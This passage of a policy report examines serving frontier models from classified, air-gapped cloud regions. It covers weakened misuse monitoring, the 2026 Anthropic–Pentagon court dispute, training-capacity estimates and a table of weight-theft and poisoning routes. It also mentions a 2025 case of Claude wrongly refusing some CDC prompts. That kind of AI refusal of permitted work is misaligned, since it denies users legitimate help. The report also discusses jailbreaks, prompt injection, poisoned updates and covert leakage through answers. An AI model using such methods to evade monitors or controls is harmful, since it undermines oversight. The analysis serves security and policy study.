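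Patches also come less often. A developer that serves its model on the internet can correct a faulty safety filter within hours and watch the effect on live traffic. In a classified region, the correction must first be scanned, transferred and tested, so a published phrase that gets round a model's safeguards might keep working there for weeks. Cleared users have less freedom to abuse it than anonymous users do, but some of them may be the people the safeguards are meant to restrain.

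The last loss is elastic capacity, the ability to get more computing power when demand rises. In GovCloud, Amazon has introduced cross-region inference for OpenAI models, which lets a busy region pass requests to another one. A classified region could pass requests only to a region at the same classification level that has the same model, and Amazon has just two regions at each level. A military crisis would probably increase demand in both at once. The agency would then have to queue requests, give some users priority or switch to a smaller model, because it can't use chips in the public cloud.

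### Who a classified region can serve

Government users can accept these losses because their data can't leave the classified network anyway. They already work on SIPRNet or JWICS, so they can reach a model there more easily than one on the internet. Chappell also pointed out that a service on the internet needs constant defense against people probing it, which an isolated one does not.

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory argue more broadly that sensitive organizations should run models on isolated networks because an ordinary cloud provider can see everything its clients ask. They mention that Samsung's source code leaked through ChatGPT. This is a good argument for keeping questions and documents on an isolated network. They are less convincing when they also list prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hidden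 biases as dangers of cloud models. An air gap doesn't change a model's biases, and hidden instructions in a document will work just as well after someone imports it.

The arrangement could also suit a lab's internal use. A lab's researchers are a known group who can work at approved sites, and they could use a model all day without sending its answers outside. They would lose web search and easy access to code libraries, but a lab worried enough about theft might accept that for its most capable unreleased model.

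Using an actual classified region for this would be awkward. Amazon's contractor service is also open to cleared research institutions, according to Intelligence Community News' *AWS launches Secret Cloud for Industry*, so a lab could qualify if it did classified work for the government. But the lab's ordinary research isn't classified, and many of its researchers couldn't get access. A private facility with a similar design would probably fit better, since the lab could set its own rules on citizenship and entry.

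Serving the public from a classified region makes much less sense. Members of the public have no SIPRNet account, so their questions would have to come in from the internet and the answers would have to go back out. Anyone could then send text to a model inside the boundary, and a malicious prompt might exploit a flaw in the serving software.

The outgoing half is worse because each answer would move from the high side to the low side, and something would have to confirm that it contained no secrets. A person could check a few reports a day, but not millions of conversations with customers waiting seconds for a reply, so software would have to release nearly everything automatically. Even a narrow connection that ran all the time could leak stolen information a little at a time, hidden in answers that look normal.

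An operator could limit that flow, but the region would then have the permanent two-way internet link that its designers set out to avoid. The IL6 rules on federal contracts and separate equipment are another obstacle. A company that met all these conditions would end up with a second, unclassified data centre for its paying customers, holding a copy of the weights.

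## Who controls a model that its developer cannot reach

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, fix weak safeguards, withdraw the model and cut off customers who break its terms. In a classified region, most of these powers pass to the agency or its contractors. Much of the public detail about this comes from a 2026 court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which disagreed over how much influence the company still had over Claude on military networks.

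### Watching for misuse

Developers try to detect customers who use their models for hacking, fraud and other harm. Anthropic, for example, says it shut down attempts to abuse Claude in cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, and gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the party. To do either, the company had to know something about its users and be able to block them.

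The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

A model keeps the effects of its training behind an air gap because they are in the weights, but most of the monitoring is lost. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security customers, has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts. This monitor can't block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the Defense Department's prompts.

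Monitoring is still possible in a classified region, but someone inside has to read the results and act on them. The agency's security staff could do this, the developer could place cleared employees there, or the agency could review the logs and release a summary. All of these options need the agency's consent. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that only the department could give a cleared Anthropic engineer access to a deployed model, and that the engineer would work under the department's oversight.

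These substitutes should work fairly well against a rogue employee, whom the agency also wants to catch. They are much weaker if the agency's own leaders ordered the use the developer objects to. In that case, an inspector general might be a better choice to read the logs than the office that runs the model.

### Patching and withdrawal

Anthropic told the California court that it can't update a Claude model the way a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model's security and evaluate it themselves with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

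The developer can offer a fix, but the operator decides whether and when to install it. An agency that likes the old version could keep using it with a flaw that the developer fixed elsewhere months ago.

Developers also need to hear about problems with their models. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A similar problem in a classified region would probably take longer to reach the company and to fix.

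Of its powers over a model, a developer most completely loses the power to withdraw it. On its own servers, it can stop running the model. Anthropic says it has no "back door or remote kill switch" for a model in a secure government system, and that its staff can't log in to change or disable one. A contract could require the agency to delete the weights by a certain date, but unless the developer had staff with security clearances who could check, it would have to trust that the agency had done so.

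In 2026, the Pentagon, as the customer, decided when Claude would be removed. After it broke with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's offices up to 180 days to remove the company's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, also ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Anthropic had already offered to help with an orderly removal.

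A developer can still refuse to supply the next model. This is a slow but probably effective way to influence a customer, since an agency that gets no new versions falls behind quickly.

### Enforcing the terms of use

The Defense Department's suppliers accepted terms for Claude that were looser than the commercial ones. These terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The California court described these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

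A developer in this position might learn of a breach from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. It could then complain, sue or stop supplying models. Even asking questions can be risky. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and the department later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the department took action, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told it that the company did not object to that use.

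A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, which requires no access to the deployed copy. This method is imprecise, since a model often can't tell whether a surveillance request is backed by a court order. It also worries the government as a customer, which Lawfare reports was concerned about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products.

The contract dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label it a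 supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed to as "safety theater". He runs a rival company that had just lost the customer, so his assessment is not neutral. Such a layer could do more than Claude Gov's monitor if it could block requests and if OpenAI's cleared staff could read its alerts. Its value would still depend on whether the department could switch it off or overrule those staff. The Pentagon later used wording close to what Anthropic had refused. It described its eight agreements of May 2026, including OpenAI's, as being for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop.

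### The government's security argument

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer and its negotiator with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic's restrictions would give the company an "operational veto" over the military. He warned that it could disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a military operation.

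Michael later gave another reason for suspecting that Anthropic wanted a veto. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their two bans. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in operational decisions and says it offered contract language disclaiming any veto.

The government soon dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off. Michael repeated it in a declaration on March 17, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time the case reached judgment in California, the government's lawyers said the department's real concern was that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version, not that it could access a deployed model.

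An air gap stops a developer from switching off a deployed model, but it doesn't stop the operator from installing a bad update. Neither the transfer filters nor the department's tests could be relied on to catch one.

Anthropic answered that the department tests every model before using it, and that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract. The second point is good evidence about the company's motives. Neither point shows that a determined developer couldn't hide something. But that doubt applies to every company that supplies the Pentagon with a model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

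### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws have different routes for review.

The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. Section 3252, the law at issue there, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The court held that this meant covert acts or hacks, not openly insisting on contract terms. It also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

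The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in a case about a 2018 law on supply chain security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what the company does.

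The majority also answered the point about the kill switch. It said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", so it will need the next version even if Anthropic can't reach the current copy. This seems right as a description of how the models work. An agency could reduce this dependence by using several suppliers or by adapting openly downloadable models itself, but it would still rely on whoever trained the originals.

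Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She inferred from verbs in the law such as "sabotage" that "manipulate" requires deception and an intent to subvert. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and being branded a security threat. Her objection is hard to dismiss because every developer influences its next model through training, so the majority's reading could apply to any developer that insists on restrictions the department dislikes.

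The two rulings can both stand, at least for now. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's view of section 3252, which it considered narrower than the 2018 law. The government had similarly told the appeals court in early September that the two designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

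Neither dispute is necessarily over. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court changes the result, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

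### Claude in a customer's own data centre

Amazon and Anthropic announced a different arrangement on December 2, 2026. Customers can now run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories, which Amazon introduced a year earlier for governments and regulated industries. In *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, Wheatley (2026) compares the service to a private AWS region. The customer supplies the building, power and network connection, and AWS installs and runs the system, which can use Amazon's Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs.

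The model runs entirely inside the customer's secure perimeter. AWS promises "zero operator access" to the data, based on its Nitro system, and neither AWS nor Anthropic can use the data for training. Customers can use Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and in some regions the more powerful Fable. The Turkish bank Akbank, an early customer, uses the service for customer support and risk management.

An AI Factory divides control in a way that might interest a customer with classified work, though it is not automatically a classified system or even an air-gapped one. If Anthropic can't see the prompts, it can't check them for misuse. AWS still manages the equipment over its lifetime, so it keeps a practical role in updates, which the customer would otherwise have to handle alone.

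"Zero operator access" is a promise about the customer's data, not about Anthropic's model weights, which also have to be on site. Customers send prompts and get answers through Bedrock's programming interface without receiving a file of weights. That doesn't establish whether an AWS administrator could copy the file, or whether a customer with physical access to the servers could extract it. A developer would want specific commitments on both before placing its best model in someone else's building.

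### The case for and against operator control

Isolation moves control over a running model from its developer to its operator. The developer decides what goes into the weights and whether to offer a new version, while the operator decides who uses the model, for what, and for how long.

The case for operator control is strong in military work. A commander can't rely on a tool that a company might turn off during an operation, however good its reasons. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, that the California ruling gives too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. The government also answers to voters and courts in a way that an AI company does not. The developer has its own security reason to accept operator control,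 since attackers could target any channel that lets its engineers adjust a model remotely.

But much of this concerns remote control, which Anthropic didn't have. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company's brief also suggested narrower measures, such as acceptance tests for new models and limits on particular missions.

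One argument against operator control is that a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails, so an operator might not notice a failure that the developer has already seen many times elsewhere. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from this knowledge and were not meant to second-guess its expertise in running operations.

The more serious objection is that operator control removes an outside check on the operator. This probably matters little for most office work on a classified network, but it matters much more for something like mass surveillance, where the agency that runs the model also holds the logs and can keep them secret. Contract terms are a poor substitute if the developer can't find out when someone breaks them. It might be better to let a cleared reviewer outside the agency's chain of command see the risk scores and report any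 breach. The agency could still run the model without asking the developer's permission, and the developer would not have to see classified prompts.

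## Whether a frontier model could be trained in a classified region

As far as is publicly known, developers finished training the frontier models now in classified regions before the models were deployed there. An agency could adapt such a model inside the region with a few servers, but training a new one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators working together, and no classified region is known to have that many. Amazon's planned expansion could supply the power, but the company has not said how much of the expansion will be classified. Training in a classified region would probably also slow the developer's research.

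### Three training jobs

The smallest job is fine-tuning, or adapting a finished model to an agency's material. The model trains on the agency's own reports or on examples of good answers, and its weights change slightly. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Take a model like Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, and a billion tokens of reports, or about 750 million words:

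6 × 32 billion × 1 billion = 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

Sixty-four Nvidia H100 GPUs running at 30% of their peak speed would finish training in under an hour and a half. Real training would be slower because mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently, but it would still take days at most. A classified region that can serve a frontier model to many users probably already has enough accelerators for this.

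Reinforcement learning is usually a larger job. The model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. This can take anywhere from a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model to a comparable amount, and developers rarely publish the figure. Much of the work is generating attempts, which resembles serving a model to users, so the machines don't all need to be as tightly connected as in ordinary training. The tasks may be harder to provide in a classified region than the chips. Someone has to bring in copies of code libraries and tests for a model learning to write software, and of websites for one learning to use a browser.

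A full training run starts from random weights and uses trillions of tokens. The developer first trains many smaller models to choose the data, architecture and settings. The research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, measured by peak speed. OpenAI also uses that capacity to serve customers, so an isolated lab that only did research would need less. It would still need more than the final run requires, because it would also have to train the smaller models.

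### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The models already in use could process classified documents but were not trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, earlier contracts had covered training only for older image-recognition models and on commercially available data.

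The training would take place in an accredited data centre, on a copy of an existing model, so the plan seems to cover adaptation and perhaps reinforcement learning but not a full training run. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see it only rarely, and only with clearances, so government staff or cleared contractors would presumably do most of the work on a model they did not build. The Pentagon also wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

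All of this comes from a single US defense official. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays the same report without independently confirming it. There is no public evidence that the classified training has started.

Training on secret reports should make a model better at military work, but it could also put the secrets into the weights. A model trained on ten intelligence compartments might repeat something from one of them to an analyst with permission for only nine. Retrieval avoids much of this problem. Fortune (2026) describes government systems in which a commercial model processes sensitive documents kept in separate, secure libraries. Such a system can check an analyst's permissions before it searches. Nobody can apply the same check to facts spread across a model's weights, so an agency might need a separate model for each group of users.

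Retrieval also makes it easier to switch to new models. Emil Michael told reporters in September that the leading model changes every month and "maybe every week", as Vincent reported. An agency can connect the same document library to a new model, but it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

Some military versions of a model need no classified training data. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contract documents show the Pentagon wanted a custom OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this language in a draft and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told the publication that the document was the signed version, then told it to disregard that answer. Whatever the contract contains, a developer could use its ordinary data centre to train a model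 to refuse less often, then deliver the finished weights.

### Amazon's planned expansion

In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. Construction was due to begin in 2026. The announcement lists SageMaker AI, Amazon's service for training and customizing models, along with Trainium and Nvidia chips. Amazon calls this the first infrastructure built specifically for government AI and high-performance computing, which suggests it did not design its existing classified regions for large training runs.

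MeriTalk noted at the time that Amazon did not name any locations or give a detailed construction schedule. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reports that Amazon's Dave Levy repeated the $50 billion figure at a company conference in the summer of 2026. Amazon does not appear to have announced a site or the start of construction since.

The split of new capacity between classification levels is not public either. GovCloud is open to many more customers than the classified regions, so it could get most of the capacity. Even the capacity in the classified regions might be used mainly for serving models and running simulations.

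The largest commercial sites, whose size Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, give a sense of scale. Epoch AI's power figures cover the computing equipment but not the cooling. Amazon does not say whether its 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) assumes a ratio of 1.2 between total power and computing power for Amazon. At that ratio, if the 1.3 gigawatts does include cooling, the equipment would get about 1,083 megawatts. The last two rows of the table are calculated on that basis.

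| Site | Owner | Power for computing, megawatts | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, which OpenAI uses | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Amazon's whole government expansion on one site | Amazon | 1,083 | 854,000 |
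| A third of the expansion on one site | Amazon | 361 | 285,000 |

Amazon's entire government expansion would thus be about as large as New Carlisle, a single site that it already runs for Anthropic. A third of that expansion would have come close to the world record for computing capacity at one site in June 2025, when New Carlisle reached about 300,000 H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach about 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028.

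Amazon can build at this scale. Its commercial site at Ridgeland went from no working capacity in October 2025 to about 170,000 H100 equivalents by May 2026, although construction must have started before October. Amazon also has access to plenty of chips. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. A classified site would need only a modest share of these, but it would compete with commercial customers for them.

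### How large a run the power would support

The total computing in a training run is:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data, for other chips and for repairs.

New Carlisle is a reasonable model for an Amazon site. It has 818,000 H100 equivalents on 1,037 megawatts, or about 789 per megawatt:

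1,083 megawatts × 789 = 854,000 H100 equivalents

Epoch AI's method note in *Largest AI Data Center* gives the peak speed of an H100 as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. Assume a utilisation of 30% and a run of 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds. With the whole expansion on one site, that gives:

854,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × (7.776 × 10⁶) = 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations

With a third of it, the result is:

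285,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × (7.776 × 10⁶) = 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

*Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates for individual models, gives Grok 4 the highest figure, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The next table shows how long each hypothetical site would take to perform that many operations.

| Model | Estimated training compute, operations | Days with the whole expansion | Days with a third |
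|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 11 | 34 |
| GPT-4.5 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 9 | 27 |
| Grok 3 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 7 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | 4.3 |

A third of the expansion could therefore train a model of Grok 4's size in about five weeks. At the same utilisation, Venado at Los Alamos would need about ten years, assuming each of its 2,560 superchips is about as fast as an H100.

These results are rough but fairly robust. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The 30% utilisation is an assumption, and a developer that trained at 16-bit precision would get about half the peak speed. With 20% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the smaller site would perform 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, slightly fewer than were used to train Grok 4. However, Nvidia chips at Colossus 2's efficiency would provide about 50% more computing for the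 same power.

The comparison with older models makes the government sites look closer to the frontier than they would be, though. The list dates from June 2026 and has no estimates for later runs, which may be much larger. In an earlier forecast, apparently from late 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents if trends continued. That is almost three times Amazon's whole expansion and nearly nine times a third of it. A classified site that opens in 2028 could probably train a very capable model, but not the largest one of its time.

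Amazon may also spread the capacity more thinly. An even split between its four classified and two GovCloud regions would give each about 142,000 H100 equivalents, enough to match Grok 4's training compute in 69 days. Amazon might then divide each region's share between widely separated zones. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates, so a developer wants them close together on a very fast network. Capacity spread over several zones to keep agencies' services running may therefore be poorly suited to a single large run.

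### Limits that power does not show

A building for hundreds of thousands of accelerators is harder to shield and guard than an ordinary secure room. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard builds on ICD 705, call for shielding against radio emissions, filtered power and no wireless equipment. Openings in the protected wall are a particular difficulty because a site this large needs many cooling pipes. They also adopt alarm rules that require a response within five minutes where protected material is kept outside locked containers, which probably means guards on site. These measures add cost and construction time, but they wouldn't prevent a training run if the builders planned for them from the start. Adding them to a finished data centre could be much harder.

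Construction and repair crews are a bigger problem because their numbers grow with the site. Uncleared workers might do some of the early construction under supervision, but repairs continue for as long as the site operates. Suppose each of 285,000 accelerators needs a repair once every five years:

285,000 ÷ (5 × 365) = 156 repairs a day

The draft standard requires two authorized people to be present in protected areas at all times. If each repair takes an hour, repairing the accelerators alone in two-person teams would take about 55 full-time technicians, before allowing for holidays or sick leave. Amazon could recruit that many, but a local shortage of cleared technicians would delay repairs and reduce the utilisation in the calculation above.

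Importing the training data is easy by comparison, at least for text, which a fast link can carry in hours. Video would take much longer, and data for reinforcement learning would keep arriving throughout the project. Because screening is imperfect, importing data adds expense and security risk, but it is not much of an obstacle.

Chips also go out of date quickly. Amazon presented Trainium4 in December 2026, before it had announced a site for the expansion. A commercial operator can move old accelerators to less demanding work or sell them. Operators of a classified site may have to destroy some components instead, and replacements must pass supply-chain checks and be installed by approved staff. This mainly raises costs, although a site that waits a year longer than its rivals for each generation will also fall behind.

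Idle capacity could cost more than any of this. When a large run ends at a commercial site, the operator can use the chips to serve customers, though Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres typically draw only 60–80% of their power capacity on average. An isolated site cannot serve the public between runs. If it cost a third of Amazon's $50 billion and lost all its value over five years, each idle month would waste about $280 million. This slightly overstates the loss, since buildings last longer than chips. Smaller experiments could use some of the spare time, and so could agencies if the site is a classified region.

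Too few accelerators in one place could stop a run, as could the operator taking them back for an urgent military need. Agencies' ordinary use will probably grow too, since Amazon has agreed a $1 billion framework of credits to speed up the intelligence agencies' move to its cloud. If training becomes unstable partway through, the people who can diagnose the problem must be allowed to see what is happening. Training might fail without anyone who understands the software, whereas a shortage of cleared guards or technicians would make the run more expensive.

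### How much isolation slows research

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows AI research. It probably depends mostly on how long each experiment takes compared with the time spent waiting for approval:

slowdown = (running time + waiting time) ÷ running time

An air gap slows the quick tests that researchers use to try out ideas much more than it slows the final training run. Suppose every code change needs two hours of review before it can run. A one-hour test then takes three times as long to produce a result, while a 24-hour experiment takes 8% longer and a 90-day run less than 0.1% longer. Researchers can work on something else while they wait, so their total output would slow less than individual experiments do.

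Thiergart and colleagues think careful design can limit the damage. Under their draft, the strictest rules apply only to systems with direct access to the protected weights. Researchers can't write and run code interactively on those systems, and someone must test and sign each program before it runs. Researchers do their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, where they can run new code in confined environments without a full human review. Staff could also work from a protected office in a city such as San Francisco, connected to the data centre by encrypted links, instead of moving to a remote campus.

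The standard is meant to let labs switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to, which depends on years of preparation beforehand, including buildings and specialized chips. The contributors thanked in the document include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. This suggests that the labs take the idea seriously, although according to the document, being listed does not imply endorsement. A major open problem is that the draft's single-site rule for systems that hold weights might make training across several sites infeasible. One speculative alternative is reinforcement learning at separate sites that exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives.

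The case that the loss of speed would be prohibitive rests mainly on competition. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, a lab that loses six months would face rivals with about 1.8 times the computing power they had at the start. Isolation would also cut researchers off from public code, outside collaborators and colleagues who can't get access. Schneier's doubts about building technology with only US workers also support this case. A lab that accepted these losses alone could fall behind competitors with weaker security, which would make its weights less valuable to steal.

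The case of the US official who got so much more done with Claude at home than on government systems mostly shows how much poor tools slow people down. GenAI.mil lacked a programming interface and agents, which an isolated research network could offer, so the case is weak evidence for the pessimists.

Automation could make training in a classified region easier or harder. Models that do research, the draft standard's main use case, don't need security clearances and could work inside the boundary all day, keeping the accelerators busy. But if a model writes an experiment in ten minutes and a human takes two hours to review it, the review causes most of the delay before the experiment can start. The lab would have to either let most experiments run without review or automate the review, and neither is obviously safe against a skilled attacker.

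A moderate slowdown seems manageable for the final training run but much more damaging for early research. A lab could therefore run its early experiments in its ordinary data centres and isolate only the final run and the model it produces. This would protect the most valuable weights while slowing the lab fairly little. However, the lab's research ideas and smaller models would remain exposed, and a thief with enough chips could use those ideas to train a similar model.

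### An existing region or a purpose-built campus

An existing classified region has clear advantages for adapting a model, because the secret data is already there or on a connected network and the building and staff are already approved. A developer with classified contracts might rent capacity itself through Amazon's contractor service. Amazon offers up to $20 million to help qualified contractors and research centres move classified work to its cloud. That could pay for a lot of fine-tuning, but training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

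A classified region is much less suitable for a full training run, because the developer would compete with agencies for accelerators, share a control plane with them and connect to a large government network that the training doesn't need.

A purpose-built campus avoids most of these problems. The lab could put the accelerators on one fast network and limit how much data can leave. It could also hire foreign nationals, subject to export controls and its own vetting. But it would have to pay for the whole site and vet staff without the government's investigative powers. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states. A campus could take years to build, while a region's existing servers are available now. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, cost, complexity and delay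 already keep many small companies and universities out of classified work. A large AI lab has far more money, but would face the same kinds of delay if it wanted government accreditation.

CoreWeave's planned classified cloud, which is meant to support training, could become a middle option if it is large enough. Otherwise, the most practical arrangement is probably to train the model on an isolated commercial campus, carry the finished weights into a classified region, and fine-tune them there only for tasks where retrieval isn't good enough.

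## Which attacks isolation stops and which it leaves open

An air gap would stop most attempts to steal a model's weights over the internet. It protects much less against a dishonest employee or a sabotaged update, and it does not protect a second copy of the weights in an ordinary data centre. Clearances and a guarded, shielded building reduce some of the remaining risk, although people with clearances were responsible for several of the worst leaks from classified networks.

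### The main routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and says that attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. The table regroups them into broader routes and adds corruption of the weights, which RAND's list leaves out. The ratings are rough judgements about a classified region with a permanent link to SIPRNet or JWICS. "Large" means most attackers would have to find another route, and "small" means isolation would hardly slow a determined attacker.

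| Route | Air gap | Clearances | Shielded building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Large | Small | None |
| Stolen credentials | Large | Small | Moderate |
| Insiders | Small | Moderate | Moderate |
| Supply chain, to steal weights | Moderate | Small | Small |
| Supply chain, to corrupt weights | Small | Small | None |
| Physical access | None | Moderate | Large |
| Stray signals | None | Small | Large |
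| Copying a model through its answers | Large | Moderate | Small |

Remote intrusion usually means exploiting a software flaw. The most useful flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about yet. Brokers sell them for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, and the median one lasts five years before an outsider also discovers it. An attacker with dozens of zero-days can defeat many software defences but first needs some connection to the target, which is why the air gap gets a large rating. In 2024, RAND did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

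Isolation leaves some paths open, such as the classified network itself, imported files and accidental connections. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests for accidental links to the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year, though it is unclear how many networks the figure covers. Clearances help a little by limiting who can get a foothold on the classified network, but the building's physical security does not stop attacks that arrive over a network connection.

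The air gap also gets a large rating against stolen credentials, which are much less useful to a thief who can't connect to the login page. The building helps moderately because the thief may have to get into a guarded room to use a terminal. Clearances do little, since vetted people can be as careless with passwords as anyone else. In a survey that RAND cites, 57% of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes. RAND is particularly concerned about emergency accounts, which can give someone in a legal or compliance office access to all the relevant encryption keys. An air gap keeps such an account off the internet but doesn't reduce what it can access.

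Insiders are already inside the air gap. It stops them from uploading a terabyte to a private account, but they may still be able to carry a drive out. The building's physical security helps moderately if guards search people and keep personal devices out. Clearances also help moderately, because background checks should catch some people with obvious warning signs.

Clearances are less good at detecting people motivated by a belief about AI. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign government. An employee who thinks AI companies should be more open, or should slow down, might help a stranger who claims to agree. RAND's experts largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed on how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

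Attackers can steal weights through a supplier, for example by hiding a program in a software update. In the SolarWinds attack, disclosed in 2020, compromised updates from a software company gave hackers a way into many organizations, including US government departments. A similar update could reach a classified region, but the hidden program would have trouble contacting the attackers, so the air gap gets a moderate rating. Clearances cover the people who run the region, but not most of the people who write its software or make its chips. The building's shielding might block a radio hidden in equipment, so the building gets a small rating.

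Corrupting the weights is easier than stealing them because the attacker doesn't need to get anything back out. The air gap forces updates through inspection, but cross-domain filters can't reliably detect a poisoned model. The building's physical security doesn't help, though clearances make it less likely that the person installing the update is a saboteur.

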